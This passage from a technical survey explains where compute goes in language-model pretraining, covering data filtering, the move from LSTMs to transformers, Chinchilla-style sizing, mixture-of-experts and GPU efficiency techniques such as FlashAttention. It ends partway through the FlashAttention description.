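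Correct weight decay also saves time in this setting. Baron and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens with settings that changed with the size of the run, and reached a loss of 3.27 with $10^{19}$ operations. With fixed settings, the loss bottomed out at 3.35 at about the same budget and rose with more compute. Their fitted rule for weight decay is

$$\lambda \propto U^{-0.87}\,N^{0.40}\,R^{0.66}$$

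The weight decay needed therefore rises by a factor of about 1.6 when the number of passes doubles, and falls to a little over half its previous value when the amount of different text doubles.

They also estimate when adding a second model to form an ensemble becomes a better use of compute than training a single model that is larger or trained for longer. For 100 million tokens, the threshold is about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. For the 10 billion tokens of the example GPT-2 run, the same rule gives about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$, roughly 19,000 times what that run uses. The rule comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, so the second figure is only a rough guide, but a run with enough fresh text clearly has no use for an ensemble.

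### From web pages to a training set

If text is plentiful, the more useful question is which text to train on. Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes FineWeb as 18.5 trillion tokens of cleaned and deduplicated text from Common Crawl. A typical pipeline has four stages.

1. **Extraction.** A program takes the main text out of each page's code and leaves out menus, adverts and cookie notices. Simple rules then discard pages in the wrong language, or pages that consist mostly of symbols or repeated lines. Poor extraction wastes compute directly, because the model spends operations on learning to predict menus.

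2. **Deduplication.** The web contains many copies of the same text, and copies turn a single pass into several without anyone intending it. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, a common method called MinHash breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words. If $J$ is the share of these runs that two documents have in common, each of a set of random hash functions gives them the same minimum value with probability $J$. The program arranges the hashes in $b$ bands of $r$ and flags a pair if all the hashes in any band match, which happens with probability
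$$1-(1-J^{r})^{b}$$
With 14 bands of 8 hashes, the method finds a pair that is 90% alike almost every time, one that is 75% alike 77% of the time, and one that is half alike only 5% of the time.

3. **Scoring.** People or a large language model first rate a sample of documents, for example for educational value. A small classifier learns to imitate the ratings and then scores the whole collection. The ratings decide what counts as quality, so this is where a preference for a certain kind of text enters the data.

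4. **Choosing a threshold.** The developers keep the documents above some score. To choose it, they train small models on the text that different thresholds leave and test them on the tasks they care about.

Scoring takes compute too. A classifier with $n$ parameters uses about $2n$ operations per token, and if only a fraction $f$ of the text survives, it has to read $1/f$ tokens for each one kept. Compared with the $6N$ operations per token of training a model once on the result, the overhead is

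$$\frac{2n/f}{6N} = \frac{n}{3fN}$$

Using a classifier with 100 million parameters to select a fifth of the text takes about 17% as much compute as training a model with 1 billion parameters on the selected text. The filtering only has to be done once, and anyone who downloads an already filtered corpus avoids it.

The threshold also determines how often the run repeats its data. Suppose 1,000 billion tokens are left after deduplication and the run needs 200 billion. Keeping the best 20% gives exactly one pass. Keeping 5% gives four passes, which is still reasonable, but keeping 1% gives twenty. A small trial can miss this problem. With only 2 billion training tokens, it wouldn't need to repeat any data even at the strictest threshold, so that threshold may look best in the trial and then fail in the full run. The full title of *Repetition Mismatch* gives such a mismatch as the reason experiments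 with data mixtures don't scale. A fair trial should shrink the selected text so that the small model repeats it as often as the large one will.

### Measured savings from better text

DataComp-LM, a public testbed built on 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, lets developers compare training data choices under the same conditions. Participants filter or mix the text, train standard models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters, and test them on 53 tasks. In the organisers' experiments, filtering with a trained model was key to building a good training set.

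*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* reports about 8× token efficiency for FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, and 7.7× faster training for BeyondWeb, a corpus that rephrases web documents. It also reports that the language model OLMo 3 matches Qwen-3 32B with about a sixth of the training tokens. All three figures are second-hand. The last one compares models from different developers, so it also reflects differences in recipe and in the teams' goals.

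Any such figure also depends on using a target other than the usual loss on held-out text. That loss can't compare two corpora if each has its own held-out text, because simple, repetitive writing gives a low loss however little the model has learned. Researchers therefore compare scores on a set of tasks. If the target is a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, switching to a more educational corpus could even make training slower, because the training text would resemble the test text less.

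### Recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025

Data filtering may have saved more compute than all the changes to the model and the optimiser. The AI researcher Beren argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Beren proposed testing this by training old and new recipes on old and new datasets with the same compute. Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026.

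For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in optimiser, learning-rate schedule, starting weights, normalisation and activation functions. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which covers far more of the web and was filtered with a trained classifier.

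Patel and Han trained combinations of the two at five budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. The largest budget is slightly more than the example GPT-2 run used. Every run used GPT-2's tokeniser, texts of 2,048 tokens and batches of 262,144 tokens. For each combination and budget, they varied the model size and chose the size with the lowest held-out loss on the corpus in question. They tuned the peak learning rate at five pairings of model size and data and fitted a formula to the results, except for OLMo 2, which has its own published rule.

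They then tested the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, and plotted the score against training compute with at least three seeds per point. To compare a new corpus with an old one, they took the old corpus's score at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the new one matched it. The ratio of the two budgets is the compute-equivalent gain.

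At $10^{19}$ operations, changing the corpus gave a 12.0× gain and changing the recipe gave a 3.7× gain. Over six years, that is about 1.51× a year from data and 1.24× a year from recipes. The section on combining improvements covers their joint effect.

On the same chips at the same utilisation, a 12× gain would cut training time by 92%, but only for someone who still trains on OpenWebText. At the average yearly rate, replacing a corpus one year out of date would give a gain of about 1.5×.

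### How far the twelvefold gain applies

The choice of benchmark is the most serious problem. Modern filters favour clear, informative English, and OLMES mostly asks factual and common-sense questions in clear English, so part of the 12× may come from the training text having become more like the test. Patel and Han's own results support this suspicion. The Pile, a corpus from the early part of the period with 22 sources including research papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that little of this material helps with the questions in OLMES. The Pile might well do better than OpenWebText on a test of programming or law.

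Beren describes the same tendency in large models, whose developers increasingly choose and write data for the skills that benchmarks measure. The saving is real for a developer who wants those skills, but it isn't a gain in learning language in general, and it could be very different for another target. Even the ranking of the recipes depended on the measure. At $10^{19}$ operations, the recipe from the model NeoX scored lower than GPT-2's on OLMES but had a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu.

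Scale could change the result in either direction. Patel and Han think that small models benefit more from filtering because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model may absorb poor text without much harm. They also expect their experiment to understate the recipes' benefits. Some architectural changes help only in larger models or with longer texts, and others have made it possible to train large models at all, a benefit that a comparison at $10^{19}$ operations can't measure. The limited tuning makes the 3.7× more uncertain, since a slightly wrong learning rate can hide much of a recipe's advantage.

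Strict filtering is also harder to sustain in larger runs. Developers often train far beyond the Chinchilla amount of data to get a small model that is cheap to run, and they would then have to make dozens of passes over a narrow selection of the web. According to Patel and Han, this gives worse results than using a larger corpus of lower average quality. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, from a project that trains language models in the open, also favour more data, based on a comparison of many passes over high-quality text with few passes over low-quality text.

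*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a much smaller gain from better data, probably only 2 to 4× over roughly the same period, with the amount of data held fixed. It starts from Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2. He matched the largest version's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while the original probably used about 100 billion. For the smallest version he needed fewer than 10 billion, which suggests a gain of around 10×. But OpenAI apparently made about ten passes over a small dataset, while the reproductions mostly saw each token once, so much of the saving may come from having enough fresh text.

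The amount of text probably doesn't explain why this estimate of 2 to 4× differs from the 12×. At 20 tokens per parameter, $10^{19}$ operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so Patel and Han's runs on it should not have needed much repetition. Their gain must come mainly from the content of the text and how well it suits the benchmark. The 12× is a measurement of something narrower than the 2 to 4×, which is an informed guess from incomplete records of how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

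For planning a run, a gain of 2 to 4× is the safer assumption when replacing a corpus from around 2019 with a current one, though the gain could be larger if the target resembles OLMES. It is likely to be much smaller for someone who already uses a well-filtered corpus. Training a few small models on each candidate corpus can show how much there is to gain, and the evaluation should include some tests that the filter was not designed to favour. AI agents may be able to automate these trials.

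## Choosing the architecture and model size

A developer with an optimiser, settings and data still has to decide which kind of network to train and how large to make it. The largest compute saving that researchers attribute to any one change in language-model training came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Nearly every current recipe already includes this saving, but it is still worth studying because it grew with the amount of compute, and such gains are easy to misjudge from small experiments.

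### From the LSTM to the transformer

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a running memory $c$ along with it. At token $t$ it updates the memory:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ holds values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, $\tilde c_t$ is the new content, and $i_t$ sets how much of it to add. The network computes all three from the current token and its own previous output, so it must finish token 99 before it can start token 100.

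The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation, has no running memory. Each attention layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

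Dividing by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps the comparison scores from growing so large that the softmax has tiny gradients. In a language model, a mask removes all comparisons with later tokens, since the model has to predict those tokens.

This helps training in two ways. First, a chip can process all the tokens in a training text at once, using a few large matrix products, because the whole text is known in advance. An LSTM layer instead needs 1,024 consecutive updates for a text of 1,024 tokens. Processing many texts side by side gives the chip more to do at once, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many it can process together when the texts are long.

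Transformers also learn long-range connections more easily. Suppose a word depends on another word 100 tokens earlier. For an LSTM to learn this connection, the gradient has to pass back through 100 updates. If the forget gate averages 0.9, only about 0.003% of the signal along the memory survives. In a transformer, attention connects the two words directly. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) calls the number of steps the gradient has to pass through the credit assignment path length. It grows with the length of the text in a recurrent network but stays constant in a transformer.

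The original paper and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) both include the comparison below for a text of $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$. It leaves out constant factors.

| Layer | Arithmetic | Consecutive operations | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | $n^2 d$ | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional, kernel width $k$ | $k n d^2$ | 1 | $\log_k n$ |

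Attention doesn't necessarily use less arithmetic. With $n = 1{,}024$ tokens and vectors of length $d = 768$, as in the smallest GPT-2, $n^2d$ is about a third larger than $nd^2$.

Even so, the transformer reached better results with less compute. On English-to-French translation, the larger version scored 41.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Google's recurrent system GNMT had scored 39.9 after $1.4 \times 10^{20}$, about six times as many. The saving would be larger at an equal score, because the transformer also ended with a higher one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a measurement by Hernandez and Brown that the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 recurrent model to perform equally well on the same task. The smaller transformer trained in 12 hours on eight P100 GPUs.

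### Changes within the transformer

The transformer has changed since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues (November 2025; ICML 2026) measured the effects of several of these changes by ablation. They reverted one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each version, starting from three values.

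| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Choice among three learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05× |

A position encoding gives attention the position of each token, and the rotary kind does this by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on position. SwiGLU multiplies two projections of the input, so that one gates the other. RMSNorm is layer normalisation without subtracting the mean.

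All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave the 7.9× mentioned earlier, well below the product of the separate gains. The target loss of 5.3 was also easy to reach. It corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200 for the right token, and a GPT-2 run passes it early in training. The table is therefore a better guide to which changes matter than to how much they would save in a full run. Rotary encoding, for example, probably matters more with texts longer than the 128 tokens used here.

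### A gain that grows with compute

To see whether gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained families of models instead of single ones. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, with 40 training tokens per parameter. For each architecture they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, and fitted a rule for choosing the rate at any size. They then fitted the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute $C$ with a power law:

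$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$E$, set to 1.9, is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is because text is never fully predictable. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows.

The ratio between the two therefore depends on the target. At a loss of 5.3, the fitted curves give the LSTM 7.9 times the transformer's compute. At 4.4, they give it 29 times as much. (Individual training curves, rather than the fits, give 5.9× at the easier target.)

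Setting the two power laws equal shows how the lead grows:

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} \propto C_{\text{transformer}}^{\;\alpha_{\text{transformer}}/\alpha_{\text{LSTM}}-1} \approx C_{\text{transformer}}^{\;0.39}$$

Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its lead by about 2.4. A compute-equivalent gain that changes with training compute is called scale-dependent. If two recipes have the same exponent and differ only in $A$, the gain is the same at every scale.

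The post-2017 improvements seem to belong to the second kind. A "retro" transformer with an older activation, normalisation, position encoding and schedule had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version. Gundlach and colleagues treat this difference as negligible, but if it is real, the modern version's lead grows by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. They also found little difference in exponent between training with AdamW and with plain gradient descent.

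Other work supports a difference in exponent between recurrent networks and transformers. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol, who found the same pattern in speech models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. This fits the difference in path length. A small model mostly learns patterns among neighbouring words, which an LSTM handles well, and further improvement depends more on distant context.

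Some changes show no benefit in small models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. Developers tested it in 2019 on models that had memory to spare, and it became important only as models grew.

### Splitting compute between parameters and tokens

With a fixed architecture and a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters to find the best split. They summarised the results in a formula for the final loss:

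$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The second term is the penalty for having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only $D$ tokens. The fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. ($A$ and $\alpha$ are not the same quantities as in the previous formula, which described loss as a function of compute.)

Since $C = 6ND$, choosing $N$ also fixes $D = C/(6N)$. Substituting this into the formula leaves a function of $N$ alone:

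$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

At the minimum the derivative with respect to $N$ is zero. Multiplying the derivative by $N$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In words, a 1% larger model and 1% more data would lower the loss by the same amount. If one of them would help more, the developer should move compute towards it. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

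$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The exponents are about 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for tokens, so the two should grow at nearly the same rate. Two other methods, one using training curves and the other comparing model sizes at fixed budgets, gave exponents of 0.49 to 0.51. These methods lead to the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the formula favours somewhat smaller models trained for longer. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the formula, disputes the confidence intervals of the original fit.

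The disagreement has little practical effect because the loss changes slowly near the optimum. For $10^{21}$ operations, the formula recommends 1.8 billion parameters, while the method based on training curves recommends 2.9 billion. According to the formula, choosing the larger model wastes about 6% of the compute. The example GPT-2 run, with 124 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, is also close enough to the optimum. The formula recommends 200 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, which would save about 6% of the compute.

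### What the Chinchilla rule saved

Before 2022, the usual guide was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which recommended putting most additional compute into model size. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule calls for a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

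Much of the difference comes from the learning-rate error described in *No Train No Gain*. Kaplan's group took the losses for shorter runs from partway through a longer learning-rate schedule, which distorted their estimate of how much extra data helps. Their models were also mostly small, and they didn't count embedding parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the new rule's saving by assuming the formula above is correct and applying both splits to it. The model sizes and the first saving in this table follow from their equations.

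| Budget (operations) | Kaplan's rule | Optimum under the formula | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 billion parameters, 91 billion tokens | 1.8× |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7× |

This gain also depends on scale, because the two rules recommend increasingly different models as the budget grows. The saving also depends on how one reads Kaplan's rule. At $10^{21}$ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues read it as recommending 4.7 billion parameters instead of 7.7 billion, which lowers the saving to about 1.3×. They trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with this budget, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares the minimum losses predicted by the two groups' formulas and finds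 an even smaller saving at large scales. Its estimates rise from 1.25× for GPT-2 to 1.6× for PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

Developers also didn't follow Kaplan's rule exactly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the formula, that split used about 3 times as much compute as necessary. At the same compute budget, the model size that Gundlach and colleagues derive from the rule would have used about 11 times as much as necessary.

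The best-known test of the Chinchilla rule compared two DeepMind models trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%. The formula implies that an optimal split between parameters and tokens could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute. Part of Chinchilla's advantage came from other changes, though, including AdamW in place of Adam and a higher-precision copy of the weights.

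To find the right model size for a new recipe, a developer can use the fixed-budget method at a small scale. The developer trains about five model sizes with the same compute, each with a learning-rate schedule that ends with its last training token, and fits a parabola to the losses. The parabola's minimum estimates the best size for that budget. If the largest or smallest model has the lowest loss, the range of sizes was too narrow. The best size grows roughly as the square root of the compute budget, which lets the developer estimate it for larger runs.

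Running costs and the number of available chips can each justify a different size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for the training loss at a fixed budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run accept a longer training run than the target loss requires. A model somewhat larger than the optimum reaches the same loss in fewer steps, so it can finish training sooner if there are enough chips to share the extra arithmetic in each step, but the run costs more.

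### Mixture-of-experts layers

In an ordinary transformer, every token uses every weight in the hidden layers, so more parameters mean more arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer avoids this by replacing the multilayer perceptron with several separate ones, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes the experts as usually equal in size. The layer works as follows:

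1. A router, which is a small matrix, multiplies the token's vector $x$ and gives a score for each expert.
2. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights $g_i$.
3. Only these experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:
$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$
4. In the backward pass, the token's gradient reaches only the chosen experts and the router. Without a correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts that then improve fastest, so developers usually add a penalty or adjust the scores to even out the load.

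If a layer of width $d$ has $4d^2$ weights in its attention block and $8d^2$ in its perceptron, replacing the perceptron with 16 experts of the same size raises the total from $12d^2$ to $4d^2 + 16 \times 8d^2 = 132d^2$, an 11-fold increase. If each token uses one expert, it still uses only $12d^2$ weights, plus the router. The extra weights lower the loss without adding much arithmetic, but by less than they would if every token used all of them.

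Mixture-of-experts models reduce training time by less than they reduce the number of operations. All the experts have to be in memory, tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts, and chips with fewer tokens to process have to wait for those with more.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated from earlier comparisons that the training gain is at most about 2×. Riquelme and colleagues reported a slightly smaller gain for image models in 2021, and He's 2024 comparison at equal compute suggests a much smaller one. Some larger claims came from experiments that did not hold compute equal.

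*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports a much larger compute advantage for MoE models over comparable dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It calls this advantage efficiency leverage. Leverage rose as the share of active experts fell, and it grew as a power law with the compute budget. It was highest within a certain range of expert sizes, and shared experts, which process every token, had little effect on it. From these results the team predicted a leverage of over 7× for a model with 17.5 billion parameters, then trained the model and confirmed the prediction. The measure leaves out memory and communication, so training on the same chips would not be 7 times as fast.

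Researchers have not settled whether the MoE gain grows with compute. In 2022 Clark and colleagues found that the benefit of routing shrinks as models grow, but Hoffmann and colleagues note that Clark's team trained every model on the same number of tokens, which could understate the benefit. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law rather than the exponents. Under those conditions, the gain would be roughly the same at every scale. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) adds that most studies keep the attention and dense layers fixed, so their MoE models may not have the best overall shape.

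Josephson's comparison of two finished models suggests a large saving but doesn't isolate its cause. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters, took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek also changed the attention mechanism and the number format, and the two companies used different data. For a recipe that still uses a dense model, a cautious estimate is that switching to MoE would halve the compute, and a larger saving is plausible for a large run with a carefully chosen number of experts.

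### The 22,000-fold estimate

Scale-dependent gains also affect how to interpret estimates of overall progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the best-known estimate, a 22,000-fold improvement in pretraining efficiency, based on a statistical analysis of 231 language models published from 2012 to 2023. The analysis assumes that better algorithms act like extra parameters and data, and that this effect grows exponentially with the calendar year. Under these assumptions, the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 7.5 months.

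Gundlach and colleagues date the 22,000× to 2012–2023, but the original calculation covers the nine years from 2014:

$$2^{108/7.5} \approx 22{,}000$$

The paper calls this a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in its data showed a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, and the uncertainty is very large. At the upper end of the paper's interval, a halving time of 22.5 months, the gain over nine years would be only about 28×. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill's argument that later models used more compute as well as better algorithms, and that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

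Gundlach and colleagues instead reconstructed the total from individual changes. They assumed a budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, typical of notable models in 2023, and extrapolated their fitted curves to that budget.

| Change | Gain at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× |
| Mixture of experts and other changes, assumed constant | 2.6× |
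| Total | 3,360× |

The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, better tokenisers, other untested changes, or errors in either estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The total is very different for a small model. At a loss of 5.3, combining the measured 7.9× with other papers' estimates for MoE, data and tokenisers gives about 76×.

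The two papers disagree most about the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates its gain at 8.4× for $10^{22}$ operations, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 19.5×. One likely reason for the low estimate is that the statistical analysis assumes the transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, about 5.4%, so it can't account for an exponent that differs between architectures. It would then attribute any growth in the transformer's advantage over the years to general progress. But the low estimate is also a reason to doubt the 352× figure, which is hard to check because almost nobody has trained large LSTMs.

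### How reliable the reconstruction is

The 3,360× figure depends on extending the curves far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations by the $6ND$ rule, and the 2023 budget is some 65,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The abstract on the paper's ICML page gives 6,930×, roughly twice the current version's figure. The statistical error in each exponent is only about 0.001, but that doesn't include errors from imperfect tuning.

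Such errors are most likely in the LSTM baseline, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and there is little comparable work on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues gave both architectures the same learning-rate search. They also found that an LSTM with two layers did worse than one with a single layer, and that removing dropout lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But they kept most other settings from a 2017 recipe, including one that lets gradients travel back through only 32 tokens. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve, which would greatly shrink the extrapolated gap. However, the texts were only 128 tokens long, which limits the transformer's advantage in using distant context, so longer texts could widen the gap.

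There is fairly good evidence that the transformer's lead grew over the measured range. The 352× figure is much less certain, and the experiments can't show whether the exponents stay the same over another four or five powers of ten.

### Progress relative to what

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the comparison model. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of MoE transformers whose compute grows about 4.1-fold each year while the recipe stays the same. Their efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's lead widens with compute. Their gain over a dense transformer stays at 2×, assuming the MoE gain is constant, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

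In this example, nobody invents anything after the first year, so efficiency measured against an old baseline can keep rising without any improvement over current recipes. Josephson's figures show the same contrast between past and remaining gains. He estimates that the transformer gave a 10 to 50× gain in large models, whereas three improvements that also work in small models (layer normalisation, rotary encoding and the attention program FlashAttention) together gave about 3.5× in a model with 165 million parameters.

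The useful baseline for a team trying to shorten its next training run is the recipe it would otherwise use, at the budget it intends to spend. Testing at several model sizes is especially important for a new architecture, but it takes a lot of compute when the benefit appears only in large models.

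## Raising hardware efficiency and adding chips

The optimiser, the data and the architecture mostly determine how many operations a run needs. A developer can also shorten the run without changing that number, by getting more operations per second out of each chip or by using more chips. But a chip can't exceed its peak rate, and beyond a certain batch size most of the extra chips' work is wasted.

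### Finding where a step's time goes

At any moment during a training step, a chip may be doing arithmetic, moving data to or from its memory, exchanging data with other chips, or waiting. Speeding up one part of the step helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a part takes a share $p$ of the step and becomes $k$ times as fast, then by Amdahl's law

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

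If attention takes 20% of a training step, making it twice as fast speeds up the whole step by 1.11×. Making it instantaneous would give only 1.25×.

Engineers usually find the slow part with a profiler, which records how long each operation takes. A few quick experiments can narrow the search, but they produce useless models, so they are only for timing.

| Experiment | Result | Likely limit | What to try |
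|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse one batch that is already on the chip | Much faster | Loading data | Simpler preprocessing, a faster loading library |
| Turn off the exchange of gradients | Much faster | Communication | More tokens per chip, faster links |
| Remove the normalisation layers | Much faster | Memory traffic | Fused operations, smaller number formats |
| Halve the width of the hidden layers | Nearly four times as fast | Arithmetic | A smaller model, lower precision |

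Bartoldson and colleagues show what happens without such checks. In their timings, the image classifier ResNet-18 appeared hardly faster than ResNet-34, which is nearly twice as deep. The program that loads and prepares the images couldn't supply them fast enough, so the smaller network spent much of its time waiting. Any method that sped up the network's arithmetic would have looked useless in this setup.

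Language models rarely have this problem, because text is compact. The example GPT-2 run reads about 1.7 million tokens per second, or about 3.5 megabytes per second at two bytes per token. The solid-state drive in Bartoldson and colleagues' list of hardware speeds can supply 7 gigabytes per second.

### Arithmetic intensity

A slowdown caused by memory traffic is harder to notice than one caused by a slow data loader, because the chip looks busy. The useful measure is arithmetic intensity, which *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) defines as the number of arithmetic operations per byte of memory access. An A100 can do about 312 trillion operations per second in matrix multiplications and move 1.56 trillion bytes per second to or from its main memory, so it needs about 200 operations per byte to keep its matrix units busy.

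In the example GPT-2 run, each of the eight chips handles about 65,500 tokens per step, and each token is a vector of 768 numbers. A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, which takes 50 million additions on each chip. For each addition, the chip reads two 2-byte numbers and writes one, so it moves 6 bytes per addition and 302 megabytes in total. Moving this data takes 0.19 milliseconds. The additions alone would take about 0.005 milliseconds at the chip's rate for ordinary arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle about 97% of the time.

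Multiplying the same vectors by a 768 × 768 matrix takes 77 billion operations, 1,536 times as many as the addition, but moves only 203 megabytes. The intensity is about 380 operations per byte. At the chip's peak rate, the multiplication takes 0.25 milliseconds, only 1.3 times as long as the addition.

Matrix multiplications can also do too little arithmetic per byte of memory traffic to keep a chip fully busy. Bartoldson and colleagues give the example of multiplying a 4,096 × 64 matrix by a 64 × 8,192 matrix, which performs about 63 operations per byte in 16-bit numbers. Increasing the shared dimension from 64 to 128 doubles the arithmetic but adds only about 2% to the memory traffic, so the larger product would take almost the same time on an A100. Very thin matrices therefore waste capacity that a slightly different model shape could use.

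### Kernel fusion

A kernel is the program that a GPU runs for one operation. It usually loads its inputs from main memory, computes, and writes the result back. If a network scales a set of values, shifts them and applies an activation function in three separate kernels, every value makes three round trips to memory. A fused kernel does all three operations while the value is on the chip. With 16-bit numbers, this cuts memory traffic from 12 bytes per value to 4, so this part of the training step can run up to three times as fast.

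Compilers can do much of this automatically. The benefit is smaller in training, as Dao and colleagues point out, because the backward pass needs many of the intermediate values, so the kernel must still write them to memory. It is sometimes faster to discard these values and recompute them.

### How FlashAttention works

FlashAttention applies fusion and recomputation to attention. For a text of $N$ tokens, ordinary attention computes an $N \times N$ matrix of scores, writes it to main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, writes the result, and reads that back to average the values. With 1,024 tokens and vectors of length 64, as in GPT-2, the score matrix and the softmax output are each 16 times as large as the matrix of queries.

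FlashAttention never writes the large matrices to main memory:

1. It divides the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory. (An A100 has 192 kilobytes of this in each of its 108 processors.)
2. It loads a block of keys and values and a block of queries, and computes the scores between them on the chip.
3. It takes the exponentials of the scores. For each query it adds them to a running sum and adds the values, weighted by them, to a running output.
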